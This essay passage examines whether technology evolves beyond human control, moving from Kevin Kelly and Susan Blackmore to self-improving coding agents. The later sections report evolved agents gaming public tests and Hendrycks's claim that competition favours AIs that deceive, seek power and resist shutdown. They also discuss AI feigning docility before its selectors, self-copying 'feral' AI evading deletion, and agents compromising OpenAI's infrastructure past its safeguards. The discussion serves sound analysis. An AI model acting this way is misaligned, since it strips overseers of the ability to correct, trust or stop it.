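To illustrate how accident shapes technology, Kelly retells a popular story about the width of Roman roads. In the story, British tramways copied that width, British and American railways copied the tramways, and the space shuttle's booster rockets had to be narrow enough to travel by rail. The part about the boosters is wrong, because they were about twelve feet across, more than twice the width of the track. But railways did take their gauge from horse-drawn wagonways, which shows that a choice can outlast the reasons for it.

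Kelly therefore uses "inevitable" in a weaker sense than usual. He borrows a comparison from the writer Robert Wright, who observed that a poppy seed is designed to become a poppy even though many end up on bagels. The comparison is flawed because a seed's design comes from selection among countless earlier seeds, while there has only ever been one technium. Kelly relies instead on self-organisation, in which large, densely connected systems settle into their own patterns. This might explain why the technium has tendencies, but not why those tendencies should suit people.

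### Steering technology

Kelly thinks that bans on technologies fail in the end, and his examples include the crossbow and printing. He thinks people can still decide what a technology is for. He says that spraying millions of acres of cotton was "a terrible job" for DDT, whereas spraying small amounts around houses protects people from malaria. He compares technologies to children, in that none is bad but each needs the right place.

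Kelly's model for choosing technology well is the Amish, Christian farming communities whose members he has visited in Pennsylvania. They judge a new tool by what it would do to their community, and they can wait fifty or a hundred years while other people try it. According to Joseph Reagle's 2010 review, Kelly concludes that humanity as a whole cannot wait like this. He recommends trying new ideas at once, while looking ahead for harms, reassessing continually and correcting damage fast.

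Kelly also thinks that the Amish give up too much. He says an Amish girl will become a housewife and a boy a farmer or perhaps a tradesman, but neither will play in a symphony orchestra. He wants few tools for himself but as many as possible for everyone else, so that each person can choose a few. This gives people much less control over technology than the Amish have, because an Amish community decides for all its members, while one person who refuses a smartphone hardly affects what companies build. Kelly doesn't specify who would do the assessing and correcting he advises for the rest of the world.

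### Why he thinks it is good on balance

Kelly claims only a small advantage for technology. If people create a tenth of one per cent more than they destroy each year, he says, the gains will compound. Over a thousand years, that rate would multiply the total by about 2.7. He attributes the advantage to choice. People can use a new technology for good or harm in roughly equal measure, but they also gain an option they didn't have before, and he counts the option itself as a good. Mozart, for example, needed someone to have invented the piano. Kelly concludes that people have a duty to make more technology for those whose talents need tools that don't yet exist.

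A single catastrophe could wipe out centuries of small, compounding gains. New options can also remove old ones. Kelly himself observes that a thousand cars bring mobility and adventure, while a billion bring suburbs and traffic jams. Someone who would rather walk has fewer choices in a city built for cars.

### Evolution without progress

Coyne mainly objects to Kelly's biology. In *My NYT review of What Technology Wants*, a 2010 post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, he says that evolution has no built-in direction, so Kelly cannot claim that technology follows the same direction. Living things have become more complex on average, but Coyne says in his review that the first organism was so simple that any change had to make it more complex. Much of life is still microbial, and fleas and tapeworms have lost organs that their ancestors had.

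When the radio journalist Robert Krulwich told Kelly on stage that most orthodox biologists see no inherent direction in evolution, Kelly said, "Well, they're wrong!" His better answer is convergence, the independent evolution of similar traits, and Coyne admits that biologists still disagree about how far evolution would repeat itself. But convergence isn't necessarily progress, since fish in dark caves have lost their eyes many times over.

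Kelly attributes the direction of evolution to the nature of matter and energy, so Coyne goes too far in saying that external forces drive evolution in Kelly's account. But Kelly invited the misreading by writing that if there is a God, "the arc of the technium is aimed right at him". Bookforum's reviewer called the book "theological".

### Firms and power

Coyne also asked why the book said so little about economics, marketing and psychology. Paul Duguid, co-author of *The Social Life of Information*, made the political version of this complaint in *Spin Cycle*, a 2011 review for *The Nation*. He counted the word "inevitable" on about every fifth page, despite a section called "Choices". He argued that blaming technology when computers crash the stock market or drones kill civilians lets people off too easily, because people built the machines. He also thought Kelly treated government as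 irrelevant, and suspected that technocrats in power would serve their own wants rather than technology's.

Kelly's theory allows people to hold a company responsible, and his advice about DDT assumes that somebody can change how people use it. But Duguid has found a gap in the theory. If the pressure to adopt a technology comes from a firm that profits from it, describing that pressure as a tendency of the technium obscures the firm's role.

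### Kelly on artificial intelligence

Kelly came closer to Duguid's subject in 2026. In *Most Improbable Agent of You*, a post on his blog The Technium, he writes that much criticism of AI "is really just a criticism of capitalism", and that the real questions include who benefits and who controls the systems. He would rather have a billion AIs running the world than three or four. He expects falling costs to bring this about, since by his figures the computing needed for a given ability halves roughly every eight months. He thinks that within about a decade an individual could afford to train a system as capable as today's best. The largest companies might still be far ahead, but he expects a personal system to be good enough for nearly everything.

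He had been less definite a year earlier. In *Kevin Kelly points a new way forward into the Age of AI*, a 2025 interview for Freethink, he left open whether a few companies would control AI and whether it would assist or replace workers. He also rejected the Singularity, the idea that AI will soon improve itself beyond human control, and expected society to adopt AI slowly.

In *Swarm Intelligence*, also from 2026, Kelly imagines a world fifty years ahead in which vast numbers of small AIs depend on one another and no company or government controls them all. People manage them as gardeners would, "indirectly, imperfectly, with observation and constant intervention", fencing some off and cultivating those that behave well. He expects parasites and scams, and defences against them that work like an immune system. When the swarm does harm, there may be nobody to blame. Spreading AI more widely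 would answer Duguid's worry about power but worsen his worry about responsibility.

Kelly's view has changed most on whether people will understand their technology. In 2010 he bet that most of it would stay simple. By 2023 he thought the most complex things in daily use were moving beyond any one person's comprehension (Cooperman 2023, *The Technium, and how Kevin Kelly Changed His Mind*). His view of control has changed less. He wrote in 2010 that people could not demand obedience from technology any more than from nature, and his recent advice to tend it like a garden is much the same. In another recent post he describes current efforts to align AI with human goals as "unscientific trial and error", and thinks doing better may require a theory of intelligence that nobody has yet.

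### Kelly and Blackmore

Kelly and Blackmore both think technology has its own momentum and that people already work for it. Kelly estimates that about three-quarters of the energy used in the United States serves technology, such as the petrol that moves a car rather than its driver. Both also use the word "selfish", Kelly for the whole system and Blackmore for replicators.

Kelly and Blackmore are closest in what they say about copying. Kelly says the technium tends "to copy promiscuously", but he treats this as one tendency among many, while Blackmore's theory starts from it. Her theory explains design better, because selection needs no direction built in beforehand, but his covers far more of the world. In her terms, most of the technium consists of memes and their vehicles, so the fact that the light bulb had many inventors is evidence about human culture and doesn't help to show that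 temes exist.

Kelly and Blackmore differ less about control than their tones suggest. Kelly writes that the human mind may be the weakest influence on the technium, which is close to Blackmore's view that nobody can control such a process from inside it. He is hopeful because he believes the process tends to give people more choices, a tendency Blackmore does not see. If Coyne is right about evolution, Kelly loses much of his reason for trusting the direction of technology, and his hopes depend on the gardeners. A gardener who decides which AIs to keep is practising artificial selection, so the swarm would not consist of temes as long as people really made those decisions.

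## Whether machines now do the selecting, and whether control is lost

Kelly's gardeners and Butler's breeders both decide which machines to keep. Blackmore thinks people are losing that role, and she tends to equate losing it with losing control. But machines could do all the copying, varying and selecting while people stayed in charge of the process, just as a householder can reset a thermostat that turns a boiler on and off automatically. People could also lose control of machines that don't evolve at all.

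### A program that rewrites itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) leaves a line of descendants, unlike the search engine, Blackmore's best candidate in 2010. Its name comes partly from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and tests it.

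The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and repair software. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. High-scoring agents are more likely to be picked and agents with many offspring are less likely, but every agent has some chance. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code to make a child. The child then attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts fifty more. On SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks, the most promising agents go on to 200.

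After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, which involve fixing real software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The winning agents had acquired better tools for editing files, and they now made several attempts at a task and chose the best one. The improvements also worked with language models not used during the run. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. The language model inside the agents never changed, so the descendants had inherited useful code.

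The result depended on which agents did the rewriting and which were kept to build on. When Zhang and colleagues let only the original agent rewrite others, progress soon tapered off. When they removed the archive and always built on the latest agent, one bad change held back every agent after it. In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, scores twice fell below the parent's before recovering.

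Machines carry out all three steps in Blackmore's test. The computer copies an agent's code, a language model varies it, and another program calculates the scores and draws the next parents. The code is the replicator, and the running agent is its vehicle. No person chooses between variants, but people chose the benchmarks and the rule for picking parents, supplied the language models and the computers, and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment with strict time limits. Some of this is already changing. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a later system, *Hyperagents*, that can edit the procedure by which it modifies itself.

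Blackmore's 2010 definitions depend on what does the selecting, not on who set the standard. If a dog breeder built a gate that let only floppy-eared puppies through to the breeding pen, the gate would be selecting the puppies, even though the breeder chose the trait. By those definitions, the agents' code is a teme. It is less clear whether it meets her stricter 2014 standard, which allowed no human intervention at any step, because choosing a benchmark affects every later selection without deciding any one of them. The philosopher Maarten Boudry counts the system as breeding for this reason, and writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) that people still determine which agents do well and which the system discards. He and Blackmore could both be right, in that people are breeding temes of a modest kind, like those that arguably existed in Barricelli's computer.

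The evolution in such systems is often shallow. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems on problems in mathematics and competitive programming. The best program was typically only four to six generations from the starting one. About 30% of the lines the language models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The models most often adjusted numerical settings, though structural changes were among the edits most likely to raise a program's score.

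Some winners had adapted to the test rather than the task. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the competitive-programming entries on hidden tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. In one case the public score went up while the hidden rating fell by 1,610 points. Selection by an automatic score favors whatever the score measures, and people may find out only later that they wanted something else.

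When a machine does the selecting, designing a good scoring method is a large part of the work. In AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, the evaluator that scores the programs is "typically provided by the user", according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts spending many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which rewards led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve chose among the programs, but the experts were still revising the criteria it used.

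### Machines in human culture

Outside such systems, machines more often do one or two of the three steps and people do the rest. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine culture*, argue that machines now affect the variation, transmission and selection of human culture. Their clearest example of variation is the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move it estimated a human would play once in 10,000 times. Professional players' decisions, as judged by a stronger program, had barely improved since 1950, but they improved suddenly after the match. Players copied some of AlphaGo's play, but they also began to invent moves unlike either AlphaGo's or those of earlier human players.

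In Blackmore's terms the new moves are memes, because people chose to learn and play them. Chatbots help transmit memes by passing on what they absorbed from human writing. Recommender systems help select memes by choosing which films, posts or people someone sees, but they base those choices largely on what that person and similar people chose before. When a song spreads this way, both people and the recommender system have selected it, and it would be hard to say how much each contributed.

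Much of present-day culture would qualify as temes under Blackmore's looser standard of 2015, which requires only that copying, variation and selection all happen somewhere in the machinery. But a standard that loose doesn't distinguish a third replicator from memes that travel by computer.

Newer experiments remove people from the process. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) describe one in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. In that experiment, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language-model agents play a donation game for ten generations. The more successful half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on GPT-4o. Selection may not be the cause, since a model might tend to rewrite strategies in one direction regardless of which agents survive.

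In AI research, agents are producing more of the variation. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026), OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents, working without help, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing complex code for running finished models. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the agents' successes on longer tasks, of four to eight hours, had required at least one human intervention.

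These figures measure labour rather than reproduction, since an agent that finishes a research task has not copied itself or chosen its successor. OpenAI says in its September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), that people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" systems. Those are the selecting decisions, but people could end up making them in name only if they relied on agents to tell them which results were good. A figure for tasks that agents complete unaided would not show this.

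### Does selection favour selfish machines?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that people may lose control even while they are choosing which systems to use. His paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI already meets all three, since developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy the successful designs. The second condition requires only resemblance, so the argument doesn't depend on whether AI contains a true replicator.

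Hendrycks expects that after many generations of competition, the most successful AI agents will be those that deceive people, acquire power and avoid being switched off. He calls them selfish because they spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. For example, if one company tells its agent never to break the law and a rival tells its agent not to get caught, the rival's agent has more options and will do better whenever an undetected crime is profitable. Other companies then copy the rival or fall behind, like the manufacturers in Butler's treatise.

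In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich reply that dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions too. They point out that many dogs became gentle because people killed aggressive ones or refused to breed from them. Wild animals tend to be selfish because they leave more offspring if they secure food and safety for themselves. Lewontin's conditions cover both breeding and blind selection, but Hendrycks's prediction fits only blind selection. OpenAI built GPT-5 and decided to release it; GPT-4 did not produce it by outcompeting other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich also quote Butler's 1863 letter, and they thank Blackmore for discussions.

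Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that breeding doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army might breed AI to kill. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees that selection for pleasing customers should produce submissive systems rather than domineering ones, but warns that a flattering chatbot may reinforce people's unrealistic beliefs.

Boudry and Friederich cite aviation to show that competition need not make a technology more dangerous, since airlines compete on safety and regulators enforce it. This is a good answer to the claim that markets always reward recklessness, but airline passengers have an interest in safety because they are on the plane. The buyer of Hendrycks's law-breaking agent gains from the crime, while somebody else suffers. Customers won't select against that kind of harm unless the law penalizes them for it.

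Pilgrim and colleagues provided some experimental evidence on the dispute. They had twenty agents in a simulated market solve arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. An agent earned 100 units of currency for any answer and left the market if it went bankrupt. A new agent then replaced it, using the language model's rewrite of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. Nobody told the agents how payment worked or whether their answers were right.

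In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In another, mistakes were free but agents paid for every token, or fragment of text, they produced. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because instructions that encouraged an agent to work through the sum also made the agent expensive to run. In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. Accuracy did not fall when the experimenters replaced agents at random, so selection caused the drop.

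The agents' instructions pass Blackmore's three-step test, and they evolved in a direction nobody had asked for. This supports Hendrycks's point that competition can spread a bad trait without anyone choosing it. The trait was inaccuracy, though, not deception or a drive for power, and the experimenters could have removed it by penalizing mistakes. Breeders have long had similar surprises, such as the potato varieties Boudry and Friederich mention that turned out to be poisonous. A breeder can correct such a fault after noticing it, as long as she still decides what to plant.

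### Going feral

Boudry and Friederich define domestication by who controls reproduction. They write that AI would "go feral" if systems began copying themselves without human supervision. Natural selection could then take over if the copies also varied and competed for computing time or money. Most computer viruses, they say, reproduce without varying, which weakens one of Blackmore's favourite examples. Some viruses, however, alter their own code to evade antivirus software.

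The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make nearly the same distinction. In their paper on "evolvable AI", whose abstract The Living Library reproduces, they contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry describes one of their examples, a program called Tierra, in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Parasites evolved, followed by parasites of those parasites. People did not choose which programs survived, but they could still shut Tierra down because it stayed in its sandbox.

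Müller and his co-authors think AI development is gradually becoming more like an ecosystem, and Boudry disagrees. One dispute is about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Müller and his co-authors say that so many people now select among the variants that the process resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry answers that thousands of separate breeders also shaped dogs and medieval crops. He is right that selection by many people isn't necessarily blind, but no one in particular controls it either. A developer can't recall a model once strangers have copies of it, just as no medieval farmer could have stopped the others from breeding dogs.

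Müller and his co-authors also argue that livestock are a misleading comparison. Farmers select for milk or wool, which don't help an animal escape, while developers select for the kind of ability that has let people control other species. Boudry points to chess programs, which now far surpass any grandmaster and are no harder to control. This is weak evidence, because chess programs can only choose moves. An agent that writes software and operates computers has many more ways to cause trouble, whether or not it wants anything.

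A further difficulty is that AI might recognise the breeder's tests. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish system could pretend to be docile if it understood how people were selecting it. They reply that this assumes the selfishness the argument was meant to explain. The reply works against Hendrycks's evolutionary argument, but a system might acquire bad aims in some other way and conceal them just as well. Boudry adds in *What Does AI Want?* (2026) that breeders always judged animals by outward traits without understanding what produced them. Unlike an AI that recognised the tests, however, those animals could not study the breeder.

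Both sides expect feral AI to be hard to eradicate. Incomplete attempts to delete self-copying AI would favour copies that evade deletion, just as antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between hackers and security firms, not the end of humanity, but he still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and his co-authors go further and want complete, centralised human control of AI reproduction. In their July *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious harm. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot enforce the line between breeding and ecology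 until somebody has specified how to measure it.

For now, people have some control over AI reproduction because it requires computers. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that, at least at first, people will decide which systems receive computing resources, and so which lineages grow. They could give up that control without any AI escaping. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) analyses "agent-directed evolution", in which a system generates and selects its own variants, and finds that it can adapt faster than either natural selection or the inheritance of learned improvements. If the system's objective is mistaken, it may also develop the behaviour rewarded by that mistake sooner.

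Boudry and Friederich find it plausible that advanced AI would plan its own development in this way. This somewhat reassures them, because planned selection isn't blind and so need not favour selfishness. But an AI that plans its successors is doing the selecting that a human breeder would do. Their argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that evolution will make machines selfish, but much less reason to think that people will stay in control.

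### Selfish genes on the farm

Blackmore argues that because replicators are selfish, we lose control of them. Domesticated animals and crops test that step. In her sense of the word, a cow's genes are as selfish as a wolf's, since both get copied wherever conditions allow. Yet farmers decide which cows breed, so a replicator's selfishness can't be what puts it beyond control.

One can still describe breeding from the genes' side. Boudry and Friederich imagine saying that a cocker spaniel's genes trick people into copying them by producing floppy ears. They think this description is misleading rather than false, because people's liking for floppy ears already explains why the breed has them. Müller and his co-authors, whom Boudry quotes, ask "who was controlling whom" when farmers bred sugar beet to contain more sugar. It's a better question than Boudry allows, since people can breed a plant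 to satisfy a craving that harms them. But people could stop growing sugar beet, and if they don't, it's because they want the sugar. That supports Blackmore's practical argument that people won't give up what machines offer, but it doesn't support the argument from selfish replicators.

Blackmore could reply that the farmer is also a product of genes and memes, and so is trying to control evolution from the inside. On that view, people have never controlled even a flock of sheep, so they have no control for temes to take away. Her warning is alarming only if "control" has its everyday meaning, in which people control sheep, because they decide which ones breed, but do not control rats. People can lose that power over one kind of AI while keeping it over another.

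### Switching off

The everyday meaning of control includes being able to turn a machine off. *Genes, Memes, Temes*, a blog post from September 2015, argued that people could stop machines by cutting the electricity, whereas nothing so simple would stop genes. Blackmore replied by email, and the blogger posted parts of her reply without her permission. She conceded that global destruction might put an end to temes. Short of that, she thought they would keep going, as genes do, if one copy of the Internet's protocols survived along with a few people who had solar-powered devices.

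In her reply, she makes a fair case that the Internet would be hard to erase. But protocols do not evolve while they are in storage, and in her example people are still there to run the devices. She would need temes that could restart and power the machines without people, which is the more distant future she described in 2008 and 2009. A better reason to doubt the off switch is that hospitals and water supplies also need electricity, so people would hesitate to cut it off even if they could.

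Switching off a single system is much easier. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The agents had got past some of the company's safeguards, but the company still controlled the computers they ran on. It later resumed some of the training. This incident is evidence about particular models controlled by one company, whereas Blackmore's claim concerns a population of information spread among countless owners. All of them would have to act, and copies might survive if some refused.
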